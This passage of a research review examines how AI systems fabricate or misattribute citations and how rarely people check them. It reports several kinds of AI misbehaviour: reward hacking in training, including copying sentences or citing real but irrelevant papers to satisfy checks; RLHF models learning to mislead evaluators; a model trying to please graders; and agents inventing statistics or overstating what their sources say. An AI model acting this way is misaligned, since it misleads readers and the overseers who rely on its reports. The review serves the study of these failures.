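AAAI's own use of AI followed the same pattern. For its 2026 conference, it gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI system could search the web for related work and listed its references at the end. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 randomly chosen AI reviews for invented references. GPTZero, a commercial detection service, matched 1,346 of their 1,356 citations to published work, marked eight as unsure and flagged two as fake. The organisers then looked up those ten. All eight unsure citations were real, one of the supposed fakes was a technical manual, and the other was a real paper with the wrong venue.

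The sample contained no invented work, but that leaves open whether the cited papers supported the comments. A reviewer system might tell authors that an earlier paper had already achieved their result and cite a real paper that had done something else, and the citation would pass a check for existence. In one stage, the model reread its draft for unsupported claims and unclear citations, but it compared the draft with the submission under review, not with the cited works. In the survey, authors and reviewers said whether the AI had suggested "nonexistent work" and whether it had correctly suggested related work. The second question comes closer to measuring support, but it doesn't cover whether a cited paper backs a particular criticism.

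Checking whether every citation supported its claim would have taken far more work. The sample averaged almost 14 citations per review, which implies that the AI produced around 310,000 citations for the conference. Human committee members would have had to read at least part of each cited paper, and the growth in submissions had already forced AAAI to nearly triple the size of its committee.

### How often readers open sources

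Few ordinary users of AI systems open the sources cited. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users, rather than asking them about their behaviour, and found that only 1 per cent of visits to a page with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. Many of these people may have wanted a quick answer to a trivial question and had no reason to check.

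*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. This gave them a reason to check the references, though nobody told them to use them. They clicked on about 12 per cent of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate for any system, and held the mouse over about 22 per cent. Their satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the students' role was closer to an overseer's than the Google users' was.

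A citation that nobody opens can still affect what readers believe. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. The experimenters randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Some participants saw links from a web search on the answer, while others saw unrelated links taken from previous participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and Ding and colleagues report that this held even when the citations were random. People trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, so some readers noticed the difference or at least sensed it from the web address. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

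Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10 per cent. This may overstate how often they read a source, because the experimenters recorded checking by mouse, and hovering over a citation showed its web address. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but it is unclear whether checking lowered their trust or doubt made them check.

Even the relevant links in this experiment were post-rationalised citations, because the software searched for matching pages only after the chatbot had written its answer. These links still increased readers' trust in the answers.

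People may also miss broken or invalid references. In the experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who saw references spent more time on their first search task and clicked more. The researchers expected them to notice when that first answer contained invalid links and to trust it less, but found no significant effect on trust in that answer or in the system overall. Some participants may still have noticed the invalid links, but the result doesn't support the idea that people reliably catch even the errors an existence check would expose.

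### What happens after someone opens the source

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), a pilot study, comes closest to testing how people check whether a source supports a claim. Six participants saw quiz questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer had a button that opened either a page supporting it or a page on an unrelated subject. Participants decided whether to accept the answer and could not search elsewhere. On half the trials, the chatbot began with a warning such as "I'm not sure".

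| | Matching source | Unrelated source |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no warning | 63% | 60% |
| Accepted, with warning | 57% | 50% |
| Accepted after opening the source | 58% | 16% |

Without a warning, participants opened the source on 30 per cent of trials, and an unrelated source barely reduced acceptance. With a warning, they opened it on 70 per cent. When they opened it, they rejected most answers with unrelated sources, which suggests that the main problem was that people did not look.

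These results are uncertain, partly because there were only six participants. Taken together, the averages also imply that when people did not open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62 per cent of those with a matching one. They should have had no way to tell the two apart without opening the source. The averages may weight participants differently, or chance may have played a large part. The planted errors were also easy to recognise, because the cited pages were about completely different subjects. Sohn and colleagues did not test much subtler errors, like the review article in the tetracycline example.

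### Comparing the two catch rates

None of these studies measured how many fabricated and how many misattributed citations the same people caught, and there appears to be no published experiment that did. *Human Trust in AI Search* looked at invalid links, while Ding and colleagues and Sohn and colleagues used real but irrelevant ones. The studies also differed in participants, tasks and measures, so comparing their results would not show the difference in catch rates. Surveys of reviewers cannot show it either, because they record what people say they look at, not what they find.

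The evidence puts rough limits on the gap between the catch rates for fabrications and misattributions. If a reader opens one source in ten and notices nothing amiss in the text, they can catch at most 10 per cent of misattributions, even if they recognise every mismatch. The same reader will also miss about nine in ten invented sources. When only people check sources, and they check few, both rates are low and the gap between them is small, so turning a fabrication into a misattribution makes little difference to whether anyone catches it.

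The gap becomes large when software checks that every reference exists and leaves people to check whether it supports the claim, as in the earlier worked example. This is not a reason to drop the software, because far more errors would get through without it. But substitution therefore matters most in the arrangement many researchers now favour. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 70 per cent of respondents fully supported automatic checks for broken links and fake references when authors submit a paper.

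Catch rates will also vary with the checker's motives. Opposing lawyers, for instance, have more to gain from exposing a bad citation than unpaid reviewers do. A direct measurement would have to plant both kinds of error in the same documents, give them to people doing their normal work, and include sound citations to count false alarms. The materials are not hard to make, and human reviewers could take a test that has already been given to an AI auditor. For *ScientistCrew* (2026), researchers redirected citations to the wrong papers, so that, for example, a sentence about one method for handling mislabelled data cited a paper on another. The auditor caught every redirected citation in all three runs and flagged no sound ones.

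## What happens when models are asked or trained to cite

In the closest test so far, Naboulsi found that asking for sources made most of the models tested invent them far more often. People who worry about provenance requirements predict a different error, in which a model that has to give a source attaches a real but irrelevant article to a false claim.

### The same questions with and without a request

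Naboulsi assembled 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. They were split equally among well-known works, real works that few people cite, and works that do not exist, for which any citation would have to be invented. The models had no search tool, so every reference had to come from what they had learned in training.

The main analysis covered 12 checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in training, from three families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each family, the analysis included one base model, trained only to continue text, and three checkpoints from successive stages of post-training.

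Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts: the question alone, the question with a request for at least two academic citations, the question with a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, and the question with an instruction to say so if the model was not certain that a source existed. A program looked for each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a model judge with web search checked any the program could not confirm. An answer with at least one invented citation counted as fabricated, and an answer with no citations counted as sound.

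| | Bare question | Request for two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The study's main result is the difference between the two changes, which is 47.8 points after a correction and 33.5 points without it. Before running the main analysis, Naboulsi checked by hand 20 citations that the databases had confirmed as real and found that eight were invented. The judge then re-examined 6,852 of the confirmed citations. This correction was not in the plan Naboulsi had registered before querying any model.

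The three-paragraph prompt tested how much of the rise came from longer answers alone. Post-trained models fabricated in 45.5 per cent of answers to that prompt, 28.4 points less than when the prompt asked for citations, so length accounts for a little over a quarter of the rise. In the uncorrected analysis the gap is 12.6 points, and length would account for about half. In both analyses, asking for citations increased fabrication by more than length explains.

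The fall among base models means less than it seems to because they mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked for citations, so they had little opportunity to fabricate. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent, as the rate among post-trained models had. With all 15 checkpoints, the main difference shrank to 41.5 points, but the rise among post-trained models stayed at about 40 points.

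The size of the rise also depended on the question. The next table gives the raw share of answers with an invented citation, pooled over the original 12 checkpoints.

| Question about | Bare question | Two citations | Three paragraphs | Told to admit uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| A rarely cited real work | 29% | 51% | 30% | 8% |
| A work that does not exist | 55% | 61% | 68% | 14% |

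The request did the most damage on questions about well-known works, where the models were best able to give a real reference. The wording may explain this, because a model that can name the right paper still has to produce a second one and may invent it.

Telling models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication for all three kinds of question, and more than halved the share of answers with any citation. But that prompt didn't ask for citations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an overseer demands sources but lets the model say it has none.

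### Why this is not substitution

Here the requirement produced more invented sources, which are the errors an existence check catches best. Substitution would have produced fewer of these and more real sources that don't support the claim. The result makes sense for a model with no documents and no penalty for inventing sources, since a plausible reference is much easier to produce than a real one. Substitution needs something that makes real sources easier to supply, such as a search tool, or something that penalizes invented ones, such as a check whose results reach the model.

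The experiment could not have detected a rise in misattribution. Naboulsi planned to count real works cited for claims they do not support, but the judge was instructed not to grade support, and the category came out empty. Misattributions may have risen alongside fabrications. The experiment does rule out, for these models, that simply asking for sources turns fabrications into real but irrelevant references overall.

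The study's rates of invented citations are less certain than the direction of the effect. In a sample that only Naboulsi labelled by hand, the automatic procedure found 78 per cent of the invented citations, and 78 per cent of the citations it flagged were invented. The study also included no closed commercial models, so it provides no evidence about the strongest systems.

### Reward hacking or following instructions

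Naboulsi asked whether invented citations are a form of reward hacking. Naboulsi reasoned that if post-training rewards answers for looking well sourced, fabrication should rise most on questions about rarely cited works, where a real source exists but the model probably cannot recall it.

That registered prediction failed. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent at the end of post-training, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. The study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with its original 12 checkpoints, and an 83 per cent chance with 15. With 15 checkpoints, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

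The timing of the rise also fits poorly with the reward-hacking account. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, trains a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. After that stage alone, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base models. They rose to 17 times after the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, and did not rise further in the last stage. Preference training may have made the problem worse, but most of the increase came before it.

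Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model to test what a careless evaluator would reward. It used only surface features of the citations, such as how many there were and whether the authors and venues looked plausible, and did not check whether the works existed. On pairs of answers from a model family left out of its training, it preferred the fully post-trained model's answer to the base model's 86 per cent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that rate fell to 52 per cent, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference therefore depended on the number of citations, and the plausible details added almost nothing. This shows that a crude measure could favour models that fabricate more, but it is not evidence about any developer's actual reward model, because Naboulsi describes no human ratings behind the scorer's preferences.

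A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and Naboulsi concedes that the experiment cannot rule this out. A model that complies with a request for two citations but cannot look them up will invent some, even if training never rewarded invention. The base models' failure to comply fits this explanation, and so does the effect of adjusting for the number of citations. Across the 15 checkpoints, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models, but only 2.28 times as much after adjusting for how many works each answer cited. That adjustment cannot cleanly separate the two explanations, because an answer with more citations has more chances to include an invented one.

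The explanations suggest different remedies. If models are only following instructions, an overseer might solve much of the problem with a better instruction. If the reward is causing it, the developer has to change the reward.

An internal sign that a citation is invented would be useful, and Naboulsi found one in an 8-billion-parameter model by training a classifier on its activations as it wrote citations. Given one invented and one real citation from questions it wasn't trained on, the classifier would pick out the invented one about 89 per cent of the time. A similar classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The result doesn't mean that the model represents invented citations as false, and nobody has yet shown that training can use the signal to prevent invented citations.

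### Commercial models and other instructions

A larger audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), appears to offer a cleaner comparison. Naser collected 69,557 citations from ten commercially available models in four academic fields. When models were not asked to cite, none of their 3,030 answers contained a citation that the software could recognise. Naser concludes that asking models to cite causes them to fabricate citations, and that they have no spontaneous tendency to do so.

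The control does not support that conclusion. Its instructions told the models "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", so the absence of citations shows that the models followed the instructions. The software also applied stricter criteria for recognising a citation in this condition than in the others. In Naboulsi's experiment, where the comparison prompt was just the question, about two-thirds of answers contained a citation, although questions about particular works may invite one. Models can evidently fabricate citations without being explicitly asked to cite, so asking changes how often they do it.

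The fabrication rates Naser reports range from 11 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 57 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but they depend heavily on how closely a citation had to match a database record. A looser standard gives a range of 9 to 24 per cent, which is probably more accurate, because a separate check found that about 95 per cent of the borderline matches were real. About three-quarters of the citations that failed even the looser standard still resembled a real title. Few looked like pure inventions, so checking many of them would be slow. Naser did not test the largest models or those designed for extended reasoning.

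Adding requirements about sources can also have side effects that simply asking for citations does not. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models without search tools to support 144 claims with references, then added conditions. When every source had to come from a specified range of years, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that software could match to a real work fell from 38 to 12 per cent, and GPT-4o's fell from 24 to 2 per cent. Yet at most 2.6 per cent of any model's references broke the date rule.

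Almost all the references met the date requirement, so a checker who looked only at dates would have missed that they had become harder to trace. This resembles displacement, but lack of knowledge alone could explain it. All the date ranges ended in 2025, and most covered only recent years, which the models knew little about. Naser likewise found that every model fabricated more when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones.

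Another version told the models not to claim access to memorised training documents. Zhao and colleagues report that this moved some references from the verified group into the unresolved one, partly because models supplied fewer DOIs, the permanent codes that link to a publication. If so, an instruction meant to make models more honest would have made their references harder to check. The evidence is thin, because Claude Sonnet's change was too small to distinguish from chance, and LLaMA 3.1-8B dropped the most DOIs, yet its unresolved share fell slightly.

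### Training on human judgement

A prompt can only draw on what a model learned in training. Training can also change which references the model produces, and how they change depends on who or what judges them.

WebGPT and GopherCite took their quotations from retrieved pages, which largely prevented invented sources. Both projects relied on people to judge whether the quoted passage supported the answer, rather than rewarding the model merely for producing a real source. However, a convincing passage could mislead the raters.

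*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. According to Naboulsi's summary, models trained this way learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody intended them to. A detector for deliberately misleading answers did not work on these unintended ones. The study did not test citations, but it implies that a rater who seldom opens the source may reward an answer for merely appearing to be supported.

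A later experiment at Anthropic extends the concern but does not repeat the test. According to Naboulsi's account, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because it was possible to cheat on them. The model misbehaved well beyond those tasks, and in 27 per cent of episodes its reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader. It still scored as well as before on many of Anthropic's standard alignment tests. Because the researchers chose tasks that allowed cheating, the result shows that a flawed reward can have these effects, but it does not show how often they arise in ordinary training.

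### What DR Tulu's reward pays for

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly let a model judge do the work. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. Most of its reward came from a model judge that scored each report against criteria written for that question. Shao and colleagues also published the formula for a separate citation reward:

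citation reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V.

Each passage the search returns has a label, which the model uses to cite it. V is the share of distinct labels in the report that match a returned passage, or zero if the report cites nothing.

F measures support. A program first splits the report into claims. For each claim with a citation, the judge gives a support score *r* of 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not. It also gives a relevance score *p* of 1 or 0. A claim without a citation gets *p* = 1, with *r* = 1 if it needs no source and *r* = 0 if it does. The claim's score is

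*f* = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*),

or zero if both scores are zero, and F is the average over all claims. A relevant passage that doesn't support the claim has *r* = 0 and therefore earns nothing for F.

The next table applies the formula to a report with ten claims that all need a source. It assumes that the judge finds no support when a label doesn't lead to a source.

| What the report cites | F | V | Full reward | Reward if only V counted |
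|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fully supporting passage for each claim | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| A partly supporting passage for each claim | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A relevant passage for each claim that does not support it | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| One such passage for one claim, nothing for the rest | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| An invented label for each claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only V counted, the model could earn the maximum reward with a single citation to any passage from its search results, whether or not the passage supported the claim. This would directly encourage substitution, because replacing an invented source with an irrelevant real one would raise the reward from 0 to 1.

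The actual formula still gives 0.4 for that replacement, but it gives another 0.6 for full support. A model therefore gets more reward for citing supporting passages when it can find them, but when it can't, it still gets more for citing something irrelevant than for leaving the claim without a source. A separate reward for correct formatting also favors citing something over citing nothing, because part of it depends only on the report containing at least one citation.

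A model rewarded for supported claims can also raise its score by copying sentences from a source instead of explaining anything, because a sentence copied word for word is always supported by that source. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of reward hacking. Their method compares the model's reports during training and adds new criteria that penalise such tricks as they appear.

On a test of scientific literature reviews, the finished model scored 25 points higher on citation precision and 20 points higher on citation recall than the version from before reinforcement learning. The citation reward may have contributed little to this gain. Shao and colleagues used it for only the first 650 steps of the main run, and when they continued one run both with and without it, the two versions performed about equally well. They did not train a version on V alone, so the last column of the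 table shows calculated incentives rather than experimental results.

### Training a model only to cite papers that exist

A Stanford student project comes closer to that missing experiment. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward for citing papers that exist, whatever they say. The model had no search tool. For an answer with N references, the reward was

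R = (valid − 2 × invalid) / N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation),

and an answer with no references scored −1. A program decided which references were valid by looking them up in two scholarly databases.

Goyal gave answers with no references a score of −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing. Ignoring the small penalty for uncited sentences, an answer in which a share *v* of the references is real scores 3*v* − 2, which is better than −1 only if more than a third of the references are real. Before training, fewer than 15 per cent were, and the average score was −1.56, so citing nothing would have raised the model's average. The model kept citing about as many works as before, perhaps because it seldom produced an answer without references, which left training few such answers to reinforce.

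Goyal trained the model on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. At the best checkpoint, 76.7 per cent of references failed the check, down from 85.5 per cent, and every reference was invented in 28 per cent of answers, down from 39 per cent. The average number of invented references per answer barely changed, falling from about 6.2 to 5.9, while the number of real ones rose from about 1.1 to 1.8.

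Scores improved on 30 of the 40 questions. But Goyal picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions, which inflates the result, and the score slipped with further training. The project used only one random seed, so another run might turn out differently.

Some of the newly cited papers were real but irrelevant. On one cancer question, the trained model learned to cite the landmark trials. On a niche question, it shifted towards famous papers on other subjects. Goyal attributes this to the reward, which depended on whether papers existed and not on whether they were relevant. The substitution theory predicts this behaviour, but it is only one example. Goyal tested for several kinds of reward hacking, such as reusing references or crowding many citations into one sentence, and found none, but the tests did not measure whether the papers supported the answers. The trained model's 160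 answers contained 119 more real references than the untrained model's, but Goyal does not report how many were relevant.

After training, the share of the model's references with a DOI also fell from 54 to 14 per cent. Goyal interprets this as the model abandoning invented DOIs, which would spare readers some false information. But the reward may also have encouraged the model to leave out DOIs. When a reference had a DOI, the program looked that up first, and a DOI that led to a different title scored too low to pass. Without a DOI, the program searched for the title and authors and allowed for small differences. Leaving out the DOI therefore removed one way to fail, although the program may still have searched by title after a mismatch.

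Either way, the references became slower for a person to check, because the average answer included about four DOIs before training and one afterwards. A reader who follows a DOI either reaches the publication or sees at once that something is wrong, because the link leads to a different publication or to nothing. After training, more than three-quarters of the references were still invented.

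## Real sources that do not support the claim

The models in Naboulsi's and Goyal's experiments had to recall references from memory. A model with a search tool can copy the address of a real page, so checking that the source exists will catch few errors. Most measurements of how models cite sources when they can search come from deep research systems, which are agents that run many web searches for one request and write a long report with citations.

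*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues established that AI search engines often cite pages that do not support their claims. They introduced two measures: citation recall, the share of statements that their citations support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a later audit by Wu and colleagues, in which the cited sources failed to fully support 50 to 90 per cent of responses from seven models. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support.

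### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues tested the same citations for existence, relevance and support. They put 130 research questions to 14 models, each working as a search agent instructed to cite sources in a set format and do a minimum amount of searching. A program paired each sentence with its links and tested whether the links opened, and a model judge assessed relevance and support.

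| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large* | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
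| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick* | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B* | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

*Open-source models, which produced a cited report for 40 per cent of questions or fewer.

For the 11 frontier models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. GPT-5.4 failed one of 2,159 link tests, but the judge found support for fewer than half of its claims.

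These figures probably overstate misattribution. The judge marked claims as unsupported when the page contradicted or did not mention them, but also in uncertain cases. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence without its own link. Many writers cite this way, but the rule can also test a source against sentences it was not meant to support. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not report an agreement rate.

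The comparison also included no reports written without citations, so it cannot show whether the requirement produced the unsupported claims.

In another experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make, raising the limit in steps from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
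|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6, while working links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. The size of the decline is less certain than its direction, at least for GPT-5.4, where most of the fall came in the first and last steps. The starting figures may also rest on few citations, because a report written after two tool calls has little to cite. A figure of 78.6 per cent, for example, could come from 11 citations out of 14.

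Substitution does not explain the extra failures. Nearly all the links worked at every limit, so there were hardly any invented sources for misattributions to replace. An overseer who asks for more thorough research could get worse citations even if no check has pushed errors from one form to another.

### Why other benchmarks report higher accuracy

Citation support looks much better on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 demanding research tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports citation accuracy on that benchmark of 78 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search. An audit by Xu and others, summarised in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), classed only about 11 per cent of 98,020 single-fact claims as insufficiently supported. Results are less favourable on DRACO,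 which takes its 100 tasks from real use of the search engine Perplexity. The best system there reached 65 per cent for citation quality.

Harder questions cannot be the whole explanation, because Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench itself. The definition of a failure probably matters more. Citation accuracy is measured over citations, so a sentence without one cannot lower it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured both precision and recall for AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. Precision was 87.6 per cent, but recall was only 64.5 per cent on the same tasks. Onweller and colleagues' method falls somewhere between the two, because it counts sentences without links against the next link in the passage.

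Graders also differ over partial support. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1 per cent when the quotations had to establish the whole claim, and 85.1 per cent when a second judge could add evidence from the sections the model had read. Many of the claims were well founded, but a reader with only the quotations could not have confirmed them.

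Nobody appears to have scored the same reports with both the strict and lenient methods, so any system's true misattribution rate is uncertain. Even at 94 per cent accuracy, a report with 100 citations would contain six that do not support their claims, and an existence check would pass all six if the links worked.

### Where the support is lost

A deep research system usually divides the work among several agents. In AI-Q, searchers fetch pages and extract or summarise what they find, researchers turn this into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with its own input on 20 tasks, so they could find the step where a claim lost its support.

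| Output in AI-Q | Share with an error |
|---|---|
| Extract copied from one document | 3.8% |
| Searcher's summary of several documents | 62.0% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator's writing | 30.9% |

Combining several documents was unreliable, unlike copying from one. Even so, 84.7 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, presumably because many of the researchers' faulty notes never reached the report.

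About 31 per cent of the final errors were claims that the responsible agent's input did not support. The rest were record-keeping errors, such as repeating an uncited note or citing only one of the two sources a sentence needed. A claim with a record-keeping error may be true, and the system may have read the page that proves it, but the claim still fails a strict support check.

TrajectoryKit, another of the three systems in the study, had a more serious problem. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that do not state them. Such citations would pass an existence check. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its citation recall was 7.1 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent for AI-Q on the same tasks. Its reports scored about as well for overall quality as those of the third system, MS-Agent, whose citation recall was 28.5 per cent.

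A model judge made these classifications. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 76 per cent of a sample of 50 sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues then tightened the provenance requirement by telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information, and ran 50 tasks with and without this instruction. This was a rare direct test of whether such a requirement causes substitution. If the orchestrator had attached irrelevant sources to uncited claims, citation precision should have fallen, but it rose from 87.6 to 91.0 per cent, and recall rose from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent. With standard errors of two to four points, chance could account for some of these gains, but the results show no sign of substitution. Giving the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes raised recall by a similar amount and raised precision to 94.1 per cent.

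### Citing pages without reading them

An agent can cite a page it has never opened, because a search engine returns a short extract with each link. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists reliance on these extracts among the typical errors of search agents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested two recent models on 65 research questions. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. Luna worked mostly from extracts, which had a median length of 585 characters.

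These agents can find a real source without learning what is in it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that checking that a source exists will backfire in this situation, but nobody has tested whether such a check makes these agents read less.

Singha Roy and colleagues measured smoothing, their term for conclusions stronger or broader than the evidence behind them. For example, a report might turn a result from one setting into a general rule while citing a paper that does report the result. Such a claim is hard to catch because the source supports part of it. A model judge compared each main conclusion with the documents the report cited and scored it from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22 per cent of conclusions scored 3 or more, which Singha Roy and colleagues regard as materially misleading. The figure for Gemini Deep Research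 was 85 to 93 per cent. The judge may be too severe, since a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62 per cent of the conclusions the judge had scored that high.

Reading the sources helped mainly when the models were also told to match their claims to the evidence. With both the full documents and this instruction, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone reduced it as much.

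Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, isolated the effect of reading more in a model with only 4 billion parameters. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the share of supported claims from 45 to 58 per cent. At 1,500 characters, replacing its search results with the right papers did not change that share, although the model cited more of the right papers. Better search can therefore improve a model's choice of sources without making its claims more faithful to them.

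### Finding a paper and describing it correctly

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, in 77.6 and 76.6 per cent of responses. But Opus 4.6 gave the right authors for 78.7 per cent of those papers, and Sonnet 4.5 for 28.7 per cent. Across all the models, the journal and year of these real papers were nearly always correct. The typical mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, which a search for the title alone would not catch.

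That study covers bibliographic details, not whether the papers supported the passages. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested how well seven models extracted data from 18 articles on how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. The models extracted well over 90 per cent of the binding values correctly, but identified the form of the protein correctly in only 80.7 per cent of cases. Attaching a correct value to the wrong form of the protein is the same kind of error as the one in the doxycycline passage in the tetracycline example.

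Romanov and colleagues also asked seven research agents to find the articles themselves. Five invented no citations, but the best of the seven recovered only 39.9 per cent of the data correctly. This figure does not measure misattribution, because much of the shortfall comes from missing articles. Even the agent that found the most articles located just over half of the expected ones in an average run.

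Newer models make similar mistakes about what a source is for. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms. An earlier human review had found that 84 of the articles mentioned it only in passing. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, supplied a supporting quotation for nearly every article, and every quotation was accurate. But Codex classed 79 per cent of the passing mentions as substantial discussions, Claude Code 40 per cent, and NotebookLM, the third tool, 77 per cent. NotebookLM also altered 7 of its 101 quotations. Some of these disagreements may be matters of judgement, since one review team made the original classifications.

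The tools also wrote literature summaries under strict rules about sources and page numbers. Two expert reviewers found these largely accurate, but one complained that they had little insight, and both rated insight below accuracy for every tool. Al Kalbani and colleagues think the rules partly caused this, because they penalised unsupported statements without rewarding justified interpretation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of neglect, but the explanation is untested because there were no summaries written under looser rules for comparison.

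Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested whether six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, could tell if earlier work had already answered a research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted conference papers, so they had probably been open until then. The systems claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered the question or differed from it in only one main respect, and 34 of those claims were wrong. Real near matches were rare in this sample, so the error rate would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

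When Zyskind separately asked the systems to compare the papers with the questions, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims, so an inability to judge support does not explain most of the errors. The systems may not have made this comparison while writing their original answers.

### More misattributions, or only a larger share?

Finding out whether misattributions have increased would require giving old and new systems the same tasks and counting both kinds of error. No published study appears to have done this, but several results narrow the possibilities.

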